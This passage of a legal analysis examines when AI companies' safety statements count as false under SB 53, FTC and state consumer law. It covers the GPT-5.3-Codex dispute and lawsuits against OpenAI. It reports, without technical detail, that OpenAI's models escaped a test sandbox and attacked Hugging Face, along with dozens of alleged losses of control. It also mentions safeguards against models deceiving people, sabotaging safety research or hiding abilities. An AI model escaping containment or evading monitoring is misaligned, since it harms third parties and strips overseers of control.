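The reduced disclosures may matter just as much, because a statement is easiest to prove false when there is a reliable record to compare it with. Under the July draft, the imaginary company would have had to publish whether its outside testers were independent, how much access they had before release, and what limits it had placed on them. Anyone could have checked statement A, the advertisement that read "Tested by independent experts", against that account. Under the final law, the company need only summarise the extent of the evaluators' involvement. The loss of protection for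 contractors has a similar effect, since the outside testers would know if the company had misdescribed their work.

Some changes strengthened the bill. The final law lowers the number of people a risk must threaten to be covered, and it expressly prohibits false claims of compliance with a framework. The first public dispute under the law concerned this kind of claim.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

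OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

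According to the Midas Project, the framework required special safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the report published with the model. A spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

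Critics disputed both OpenAI's reading of the documents and its factual claims. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff, including an internal safety advisory group.

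The allegation raises the separate legal issues of whether OpenAI complied with its framework and whether it made a false statement about complying. To decide whether OpenAI complied, a court would have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading wouldn't be a defence. OpenAI is in a stronger position on the statement because it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. A reader of the report could therefore see what the company meant by compliance. If the interpretation was wrong but reasonable, the good-faith exception would probably apply.

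The timing is less helpful to OpenAI. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but the developer must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days. OpenAI presented its explanation as a clarification of what the framework already meant. If the explanation removed a safeguard that the old text required, OpenAI should have amended the framework. Otherwise, a developer could relax any rule by announcing on the day of release that the rule had always meant something else.

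A spokesperson for the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the model appears to have followed, so the dispute settled nothing about the law. It does show how much depends on the drafting of frameworks, because legislators let companies decide how strong to make them. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A company that writes its framework precisely makes its own violations easier to prove, so a lawyer trying only to limit liability would advise vaguer language.

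### The Hugging Face attack

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and other tools. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under the statute's definitions, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The July 2025 draft also covered losses of control that damaged property, so it might have applied.

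OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The legislative session had only days left, and it was unclear whether legislators could act in time. The request concerned monitoring, security and serious incidents rather than false statements. But better incident reporting would make false statements easier to detect, because officials could compare a company's assurances with what had happened.

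Companies had been giving such assurances. The California Attorney General's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began. The office also alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

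A false assurance about containing models with advanced hacking abilities looks like a statement about the management of catastrophic risk. Yet the caption of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is easier for the state to use because it doesn't require connecting a statement to a catastrophic risk and has no good-faith exception. SB 53 also wouldn't provide everything the state wants, since its only remedy for a false statement is a civil penalty. The state is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

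OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published since the attack. Those reports may be relevant to what the court should order now, but they don't answer the allegation that the company's earlier assurances were misleading.

### New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress

New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions of SB 53 with stronger requirements, and OpenAI backed both, according to The Next Web. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

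New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, had a narrower prohibition than California's law. It covered only statements that a developer knew to be false or materially misleading and that were "in or regarding" the documents the act required. It would have applied to a false claim in an interview if the claim concerned the company's published safety plan, but probably not if it concerned the dangers of AI in general. Legislators later rewrote much of the act on California's model, so this limit is less likely to matter. Fines under the act reach $1 million for a first violation.

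Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California's legislators removed from their own bill. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its framework will, in effect, also check whether the company's claim to have followed it was true.

The European Union's AI Act covers false statements mainly when companies make them to regulators. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision doesn't apply to interviews or blog posts, so a company could mislead the public without breaching it.

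Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company for answering a formal request incompletely. California's SB 53 has no equivalent penalty, though the state has run into the same problem. The Attorney General's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, information that was already public and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law, though several bills were pending in December 2026. If one of them passed, California's clause could lose force, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

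### Statement B: "The safeguards required by our safety framework were in place at release"

Statement B appears in a large frontier developer's system card, so it is clear who made the statement and that the law covers the company. The statement is also clearly about whether the company complied with its framework.

Suppose the framework requires a filter that blocks help with biological weapons "wherever customers can use the model". On the day of release, the filter works in the company's chatbot app but not in the separate service that other businesses use to connect their software to the model. The company discovers this nine days later and fixes it.

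The statement was false because one required safeguard was missing from one of the two services. It was probably also material. For nine days, anyone with access to the business service could have asked the model for help that the company had told the public it would block, and an official judging the release would want to know that.

The outcome would then depend on whether the good-faith exception applies, which depends on how the mistake happened. If engineers tested the filter on both services the evening before release and a last-minute update broke it, the company had good grounds for its statement. If the team tested only the app and assumed the other service worked the same way, the company was sincere but probably not reasonable. If an engineer warned the manager responsible for the system card and the manager published it anyway, the company couldn't claim good faith.

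The case is harder if the engineer's warning never reached the person who wrote the card. The statute doesn't specify whose good faith counts when knowledge is spread across a company. If a court looked only at the writer's state of mind, companies would benefit from keeping their writers uninformed. The reasonableness requirement should prevent most of this, since a reasonable company asks its engineers whether a safeguard works before telling the public that it does.

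After the ninth day, the company knows the sentence is false. It isn't clear whether leaving the system card online uncorrected counts as making the statement again. But an executive who repeated the sentence in an interview would be making a new statement, which the company could no longer call an honest mistake. It would be safer to correct the card promptly and note the date of the change.

Even if the exception excuses the statement, the company failed to comply with its own framework for nine days and could owe up to $1 million for that violation. The engineer who noticed the fault could report it to the Attorney General with protection from retaliation, but an outside evaluator would not have the same protection. If the company had known about the fault at release, it could have made statement B accurate by adding "in our chatbot app", but readers would then have learned that it was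 releasing the model in breach of its framework.

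## Whether interviews, posts and employees' remarks are covered

A system card is a company's own document, so the company clearly made statement B. Interviews are harder to classify. Suppose the imaginary company's chief executive tells a podcast host, "Outside experts test every model before we release it," but the company skipped outside testing for its latest model. That sentence would almost certainly be deceptive in an advertisement. To act on the podcast remark, a regulator would also have to show that the law applies to interviews, and that the company, the executive or both are responsible for what the executive said.

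### Which channels the laws cover

The main laws on deception use quite different wording.

| Law | What it applies to | Does this include the podcast remark? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce" | Probably, if customers would take it as a claim about the product |
| Lanham Act | Statements in "commercial advertising or promotion" | Probably not |
| California's Unfair Competition Law (section 17200) | Any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and misleading advertising | Probably |
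| California's False Advertising Law (section 17500) | Statements about goods or services, made by any means, with intent to sell them | Only if the executive spoke at least partly to sell the product |

The prohibition in Section 5 doesn't mention advertising, and the FTC has brought many cases over privacy policies, which companies publish to inform users rather than to attract them. The main limit is that the claim must be material to consumers. A claim that outside experts test every model could affect whether a parent pays for a subscription, but a claim about what the company would do if a foreign rival built a dangerous model probably couldn't.

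The FTC has tried at least once to hold a company liable for its owner's interviews. In 2010 it charged the pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful, its owners Stewart and Lynda Resnick, and its president Matthew Tupper with making unsupported health claims. The FTC's lawyers challenged several media interviews as well as advertisements. In one interview, Lynda Resnick told Newsweek that the juice was the one thing that would keep a man's PSA normal (PSA is a protein doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer). An administrative law judge ruled in 2012 that the interviews weren't advertisements. In 2013 the commissioners held the company liable for 36 advertisements and promotional items, but not for the interviews.

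The POM case gives executives less protection than it may seem to. The FTC charged POM partly under Section 12 of the Act, which prohibits false advertisements for food, drugs and a few other products, so it mattered whether the interviews were advertisements. Section 12 doesn't apply to AI models. In an AI case, the FTC could rely on Section 5 alone and argue that a false claim in an interview is a deceptive practice even if it isn't an advertisement. No court appears to have ruled on this argument in a case about an AI executive's interview.

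A company can also turn an interview into an advertisement by reusing it. If the imaginary company put a clip of the podcast on its subscription page, the FTC could treat the clip like any other marketing. An interview can also be evidence even if it isn't itself unlawful. If the chief executive said on the podcast that customers choose the company because outsiders test its models, the FTC could use the remark to show that a claim about outside testing in an advertisement was material.

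The Lanham Act is narrower, because courts generally require that the speaker was trying to persuade customers to buy something and that the message reached a substantial part of the market. A popular podcast would reach enough people, but an answer to a host's question about AI risk may not be promotional. In *Boule v. Hutton* (2003), a dispute over whether some paintings were genuine, a federal appeals court held that art dealers' comments to a magazine reporter fell outside the Act. A competitor would have a better case if the chief executive had used the interview to compare the two companies' products.

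California's laws go further. The False Advertising Law covers statements made in any "manner or means whatever", including on the internet and by "public outcry or proclamation", but only if the speaker intends to sell something and the statement concerns what is for sale. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't have these limits, because a misleading statement can be a fraudulent business practice without being an advertisement.

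In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a campaigner used both California laws to sue Nike over press releases and letters defending the treatment of workers in its suppliers' factories. Some of the letters went to newspaper editors and university presidents. The California Supreme Court decided that the statements were commercial speech and let the case proceed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. Nike's statements were about how its suppliers made its shoes rather than their quality. An AI company's claims about its internal testing are similar, since they also describe what happens before a product reaches customers.

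None of these laws distinguishes between a company's official account and an executive's personal one. Many executives announce products on their personal accounts, and a post that links to a new model's subscription page is hard to tell from an advertisement. A reply in an argument about AI policy is much less likely to count as advertising, even from the same account.

Testimony to legislators is the least like advertising. Courts usually don't impose civil liability for attempts to persuade the government, and the company's customers aren't the intended audience. Lying to Congress can be a federal crime, but prosecutors must prove the witness knew the statement was false.

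### When a remark counts as the company's

Attribution is the legal question of whether a person's words count as a company's own statement. Deceptive practices laws mostly leave this to general agency law, which makes a company responsible for statements by people with actual or apparent authority to speak for it.

A person has actual authority if the company gave them permission to speak for it, either expressly or by giving them a job that involves doing so. For example, a press officer answering a journalist's question has actual authority.

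Apparent authority depends on what the company has led outsiders to believe. If the company introduces an engineer at a launch event as the person in charge of testing, the audience can reasonably take the engineer's claims about testing as the company's. This is true even if an internal policy forbids the engineer to discuss results, because the audience doesn't know about the policy. But employees can't create apparent authority by themselves, for example by posting "I speak for everyone at this company."

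A chief executive almost always has authority to describe the company's products and practices. Saying "these are my personal views" might keep an opinion about tax policy from being attributed to the company, but it is unlikely to do so for a factual claim about whether the company tested its model. The podcast remark is therefore very probably the company's statement as well as the executive's.

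Companies can also be responsible for what people they don't employ say. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), a federal appeals court held a seller of property investment courses responsible for false claims by another firm's telemarketers, who were selling the courses for his company. By the same reasoning, an AI company could be responsible for what a hired spokesperson says about its safeguards.

Readers may mistake employees who praise their employer's products for satisfied customers. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the FTC Act to testimonials, say that an employee who promotes the employer's product should disclose the connection. The company can also be liable for misleading endorsements, but the FTC doesn't expect it to monitor everything its employees post. A company that asks its staff to share a claim about a new model faces a much greater risk of liability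 than one whose engineer posts unprompted.

SB 53 doesn't specify when an individual's remark counts as the developer's. A court would probably apply the ordinary law of agency, so a chief executive's false claim about catastrophic risk in an interview could put the company in breach. Courts also generally attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company. If the chief executive said the company had tested for a risk but knew it had skipped the testing, the company would find it very hard to rely on the good-faith exception.

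### When the speaker is personally liable

An executive and the company can both be liable for the same statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to "persons" as well as corporations. Under decisions such as *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), the FTC can obtain an order against an individual who took part directly in the deception or had authority to control it. To make the individual pay, the FTC must also prove that the person knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected deception and avoided finding out.

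An individual can be held liable without owning the company. In the POM case, Tupper objected that he had worked under the Resnicks' control, but in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the finding against him because he had taken part in the advertising.

This test is easier to meet for an interview than for most advertisements, because a chief executive may never have seen a particular advertisement but clearly made the remarks on the podcast. Any dispute would mainly be about what the executive knew. If the head of testing had warned the chief executive a week earlier that nobody outside the company had examined the new model, the FTC could seek money as well as an order. If the chief executive relied on an outdated briefing note and had no reason to doubt it, the FTC could probably obtain only an order.

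California courts also require more than a senior position for personal liability. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they have based it on the individual's participation in the unlawful practice and control over it. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a state appeals court ruled that a defendant could not be liable under this law merely because of someone else's conduct. The False Advertising Law expressly covers employees as well as companies, but an employee must still have intended to sell something.

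Claims against chief executives often fail when they rest mainly on the executives' control of the company. In November 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Mark Zuckerberg from suits in which families accused Meta of harming children and hiding the risks. The judge held that control of a company was not enough without specific facts about what Zuckerberg personally did wrong.

An executive named in the announcement of a legal action may not be a defendant. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an investigation into both in August 2026, but the subpoena demanded a response from OpenAI. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a private suit in San Francisco, does name Altman as an individual defendant. It includes a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but most of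 its seven claims concern defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users and to victims of violence. The state accuses the defendants of endangering children, giving advice on suicide and murder, and overstating how reliable the chatbot is. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

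In the third claim, the state accuses all the defendants, including Altman, of deceptive practices and lists five deceptions. Elsewhere in the complaint, it quotes or describes many of Altman's remarks, some of which relate to items on the list.

| Alleged deception | Related remark by Altman in the complaint | How Florida uses the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe and that safety is core to OpenAI's mission | At a TED event in 2025, he said that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them while "the stakes are relatively low" | Background, to show that he put progress ahead of safety |
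| Claiming that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks | He promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | An example of OpenAI's marketing |
| Giving ChatGPT human characteristics, for example by having it use "I" and emotional language | None | Not applicable |
| Claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | In 2022, he told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved all of them | Background, to show a pattern of deception |
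| Failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers | In 2015, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world | Background, to show that he knew of the dangers |

The state doesn't say who made each claim in this list, or when. But it incorporates all its earlier allegations by reference, so it could still argue that some of Altman's public remarks were deceptive. His remark about PhD-level experts is the most promising example, because he was promoting a product and the state describes the remark as promotion. The remark is less useful to a state concerned about safety, because it is a claim about ability.

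Many of the other remarks warn about AI rather than reassure customers. In 2023, Altman warned that AI might design new pathogens or hack into computer systems. Florida uses these warnings to show that he knew about the dangers. But Altman could argue that anyone who heard them was less likely to think AI was safe. Florida could answer that warnings about pathogens and human extinction don't tell parents that a chatbot might encourage their child to self-harm.

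The background also includes OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to safety research and several allegations that Altman lied to colleagues. A lie to the board might help prove what he knew when OpenAI made claims to the public, but it wouldn't itself be a deceptive practice against consumers.

Florida relies mainly on Altman's control of the company to hold him responsible. It alleges that he took part in or approved the deceptive conduct, personally chose which ChatGPT features to release, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested that model for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before Google released a competing model. These allegations are more specific than a claim that he ran OpenAI, but they concern his decisions about the product and don't show that he personally made a false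 statement to customers about its safety.

Florida's separate claim for fraudulent misrepresentation is against OpenAI only, not its chief executive, Altman. The claim rests on the company's statements that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is core to its mission. His absence from the claim is notable because the complaint has a whole chapter on his honesty. The state may have thought it easier to prove fraud from published company statements than from his remarks.

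Florida's law applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods or services. Interviews aren't on that list, so the state would have to show that an executive's interview advertised ChatGPT or solicited customers. But the law doesn't require proof of actual knowledge. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so carelessness could be enough.

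OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it, Boone reported. It was responding to suits by at least eight states over the chatbot's effects on its users. In that response, OpenAI didn't address whether Altman is personally liable.

So far the Florida case has mostly been about which court should hear it. By July the suit was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida was trying to return it to Highlands County (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). In September a federal judge sent it back to the state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla.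 AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request or on whether anyone deceived consumers.

### California's suit over testing and monitoring

California's suit is more closely related to catastrophic risk, but Altman isn't a defendant. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed "Does", standard placeholders that let plaintiffs in California add defendants later. The state's Attorney General could therefore add an executive if evidence of personal involvement emerged.

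The state alleges that OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments were misleading because the company didn't follow its own policies and continued testing despite signs that its safeguards were inadequate. In particular, the state alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

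That allegation matters because the assurances vary in how easily a court could judge them. OpenAI could defend "robust" as an opinion and argue that calling a test environment secure doesn't guarantee that nothing will ever escape. It would have more trouble defending a statement that it monitored models continuously if it didn't. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't by itself prove that the earlier assurances were false, since good safeguards can fail. Evidence that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier escapes would be stronger, because it would show that the monitoring wasn't working when the company was describing it to the public.

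California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Publishing an incomplete list isn't necessarily deceptive, but it may be if readers would reasonably think the list was complete. OpenAI might also have defined an incident differently in its public reports, so the court would have to compare the definitions before concluding anything from the two numbers.

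SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's caption or opening paragraphs, and Xinhua and Headwaters Wire mention only unfair competition and nuisance as the legal basis. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because violating another statute can also violate the Unfair Competition Law. A proven failure to follow the Preparedness Framework might be such a violation, at least if it happened after SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

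The caption also leaves out the False Advertising Law, although the California Attorney General has combined it with the Unfair Competition Law before, as in *People v. Hyundai*. A false advertising claim could have added a second penalty for each violation. But the state would have had to prove that OpenAI made its assurances to sell something, which would have been difficult because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The Unfair Competition Law avoids this difficulty, and the state is seeking that law's $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation.

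If the court accepts California's theory, it will be treating public assurances about internal research as a business practice, even though nobody could buy the models. That would make it easier to bring a case over an executive's interview on the same subject. OpenAI could object that statements about research models aren't about anything it sells. The state would presumably answer that customers care how a company behaves while developing its products, much as Nike's customers cared about its suppliers' factories.

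In its public response, OpenAI said that it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. But the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena it received on September 30, according to Headwaters Wire. OpenAI also said that the July attack didn't affect customer data or the functioning of its products, according to Xinhua. That doesn't answer the allegation that customers had been misled about testing. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the claims yet.

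### Statement E: "Nobody here knows how to control the next model"

Suppose a research engineer at the imaginary company posts statement E from a personal account, and her profile names her employer. Suppose also that several of her colleagues believe they know how to control the next model. Her statement is then false if readers take it literally.

A claim that an employee posts on her own account is probably not the company's statement if the company didn't ask her to post it. Naming an employer in a profile doesn't give someone authority to speak for the employer. The answer might be different if she led the company's safety team and the company regularly directed journalists to her account. It would also be different if the company's official account reposted the claim with approval, because the company would then be making the statement itself.

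The statement is hers, but probably none of the laws discussed here would make her liable for it. She isn't trying to sell anything, so the False Advertising Law doesn't apply. Her post is more likely to put customers off than to win them, so it isn't an endorsement, and the FTC would have little reason to treat it as deceptive marketing. SB 53 prohibits false statements by developers, and she isn't one. Many readers would also take "nobody here knows" as a blunt expression of worry rather than a factual claim about every employee.

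Suppose she had instead posted, "Our next model is completely under control." The company still wouldn't automatically be responsible. But because the post would promote the company's product, the FTC could treat it as an endorsement, and the company would risk liability if it had encouraged staff to post such claims. The rules are therefore more likely to cover an employee's false reassurance than a false alarm, which makes sense for laws that protect customers from sellers. This also leaves employees freer to raise concerns, although SB 53 wouldn't protect this engineer from being fired over a public post.

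Statement E might still hurt the company in court. In federal court, a plaintiff can generally use an employee's statement about her own work as evidence against her employer, even if the employer never authorised it. California's state courts are stricter and generally require the employee to have had authority to speak for the company. If the company had advertised that its next model was fully controllable, a plaintiff in federal court could use the engineer's post to argue that people inside the company knew otherwise.

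### What remains uncovered or unsettled

The following remarks show where the gaps are, assuming each is false, material and not repeated in any marketing.

| Remark | Deceptive practices laws | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive on a podcast: "Outside experts test every model for weapons risks before release." | Probably covered as a claim about the product, but no court has settled whether Section 5 covers an unpaid interview of this kind | Probably covered, if a court attributes the remark to the company |
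| Chief executive on a podcast: "Our research models can't get out of our test environment." | Unsettled; California's suit may decide whether such assurances are a business practice | Probably covered, if an escape could cause a catastrophe |
| Chief executive in testimony: "We have never lost control of a model." | Probably not covered | The wording could cover it, but the company would object that the constitution protects its right to petition the government |
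| Chief executive in a post: "Our competitor doesn't test its models for weapons risks." | Covered only if the post is promotional; the competitor could then sue under the Lanham Act | Not covered, because the risk doesn't come from the company's own models |
| Engineer in a personal post: "Our new model passed every weapons test." | The FTC could treat it as an endorsement; the company's liability would depend on its role | Unsettled; a court would have to decide whether the engineer spoke for the company |

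SB 53 penalizes only large frontier developers, so a chief executive wouldn't owe the penalty even for a remark the statute covers. To hold an executive personally responsible, a state has to use consumer law or something like it. Florida is attempting this against Altman, but mostly on the basis of his control over OpenAI. No court appears to have decided whether a chief executive is personally liable under consumer law for a false claim about AI safety that he makes in an interview.

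## When a broken safety promise is a false statement

A claim that outside experts tested a model is either true or false when someone makes it. A safety commitment is harder to judge because it concerns the future. If a chief executive promises a research team more computing power in March and the team still hasn't received it in December, the company has broken its promise, but that alone doesn't prove that the chief executive lied. To prove a lie, someone usually has to show what the chief executive intended in March.

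### Five kinds of statement

| Kind | Example | When it is false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Present or past fact | "We tested this model for weapons risks." | The company didn't do the testing |
| Promise | "We will test every future model for weapons risks." | The speaker didn't intend to do it when making the promise |
| Prediction | "Next year our safeguards will stop nearly every attack." | The speaker didn't believe it, or had no basis for it when listeners would assume there was one |
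| Opinion | "Our testing is thorough enough." | The speaker didn't hold the opinion, or it implied facts that were untrue |
| Puffery | "Nobody cares more about safety than we do." | Not by itself, because reasonable people don't rely on it |

A promise concerns something the speaker can choose to do, while a prediction also depends on events the speaker doesn't control. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its Superalignment team contained both. The company promised computing power, which it could choose to deliver. It also set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years, and warned that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". The announcement won't be false if those problems remain unsolved in July 2027.

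The line between puffery and fact depends largely on whether anyone could check the claim. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court held that, in advertisements for a slow-growing grass, the slogan "Less is More" was puffery but "50% Less Mowing" was a factual claim. By the same reasoning, a court could test almost nothing in an AI company's claim that it "invests heavily in safety," whereas a promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety includes a quantity that can be checked.

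### Promises the speaker never meant to keep

Courts have long treated an insincere promise as a false statement. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve buildings and expand the business, when they really wanted it to pay existing debts. The court held that a lender could sue for deceit because the directors had misstated their intention, and a person's intention is a fact, though a hard one to prove.

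US courts apply the same rule, which lawyers call promissory fraud. California's Civil Code lists a promise made "without any intention of performing it" as a form of deceit. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs more than the broken promise to prove the speaker was insincere. Plaintiffs therefore look for other evidence, such as a private message that contradicts the promise or proof that the speaker never had the means to keep it.

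In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide* (2016), an appeals court overturned a fraud verdict for which the trial judge had imposed a $1.27 billion penalty. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, had agreed by contract to sell good-quality loans to two government-sponsored companies, and a jury found that it had knowingly sold them bad ones. The appeals court held that deliberately breaking a promise that was sincere when made is a breach of contract but isn't by itself fraud, and the government hadn't proved that Countrywide meant to break its promises when it signed the contracts.

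Carelessness generally isn't enough either. California's appeals courts have refused to recognise a claim for a negligent false promise, so a chief executive who sincerely promises chips without checking whether the company can spare them hasn't committed fraud.

Even when a broken promise isn't a false statement, it can be a breach of contract or an unfair practice. A business customer that negotiated a safety promise into its contract could sue for breach. A pledge to the public usually isn't a contract, because no one has given the company anything in return for it. The FTC can also treat a broken promise as an unfair practice without calling it deceptive. Orkin, a pest control company, promised customers that its annual fee would never rise, then raised it for more than 200,000 of them. The FTC ruled that this was unfair, and an appeals court agreed in 1988. To prove unfairness, the FTC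 must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Orkin's customers could show the extra charge on their bills, but a chatbot's customers would struggle to show what they lost when its developer spent less on safety research than it had promised.

### Promises that also describe the present

Some promises include a claim about the present. If a company says, "Our independent safety board will review every launch," listeners will assume that the board exists. If it doesn't, the statement is false when it is made, whatever the company intends to do later. Similarly, a company that promises to spend a set share of its budget may imply that it has worked out roughly how much that would cost.

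Repeating a promise creates a new statement. Suppose a company sincerely promises something in January and abandons the plan in June. If the chief executive tells an interviewer in September that the company "remains committed" to the plan, that is a false claim about the company's current policy, and a plaintiff does not need to prove what anyone thought in January.

The FTC has brought many such cases about privacy. In 2014 it settled with fourteen companies that claimed to hold current certificates under the Safe Harbor programme, which set rules for moving Europeans' data to the United States. The companies had let the certificates lapse but left the claim on their websites.

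Other privacy cases come closer to punishing the breach itself. Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised never to share its customers' personal information, then tried to sell its customer list when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued for deception on the grounds that the attempted sale contradicted the promise, not that Toysmart had intended to break the promise when it wrote it. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information without their consent, but rented it to marketers. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it had already collected. The FTC charged that the broken promise was deceptive and that the retroactive change was unfair. Both companies settled.

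In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Four days later, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argued that the FTC could enforce them as it had enforced privacy promises. The article says two commitments are specific enough to enforce immediately: testing models for a list of risks, and publicly reporting their capabilities and limitations. It concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies some room, but notes that the FTC judges a statement by how an ordinary consumer would understand it. It also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases settled, so courts have seldom tested the theory.

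The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over a broken AI safety commitment since then. One reason may be that the comparison with privacy is imperfect. Toysmart's customers handed over their information after the company promised to protect it, and selling it would have affected those same people. A chatbot subscriber gives up nothing comparable in return for a pledge about research. The FTC would probably have a stronger case if a company broke a commitment to test its models, since customers use the models the company promised to test.

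### The European rule on codes of conduct

European consumer law deals with one kind of broken promise directly. Under Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct if:

- the trader agreed to follow the code;
- the commitment is firm rather than aspirational, and someone can verify whether the trader kept it;
- the trader indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it;
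- the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they wouldn't have taken otherwise.

In Europe, the trader's intent when it signed doesn't matter, so a company that meant to comply but later failed could be liable there for conduct that wouldn't be fraud in California.

The directive defines a code of conduct as rules for the traders who agree to follow them, so one company's own safety framework probably doesn't count. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is a better candidate. Its safety chapter commits companies to write a safety framework and follow it. If a company told European consumers that it followed the code but skipped an assessment the code required, a consumer authority could argue that it had misled them. No authority appears to have tried this. A company can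 avoid the rule by never mentioning the code to its customers.

Since September 27, 2026, the directive has required any company that advertises its future environmental performance to have a detailed, public and realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must regularly check the company's progress. The EU has no equivalent rule for promises about AI safety.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

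OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the best-known safety commitment that a company has allegedly broken. A court would have to decide what OpenAI promised before it could decide whether the company broke that promise.

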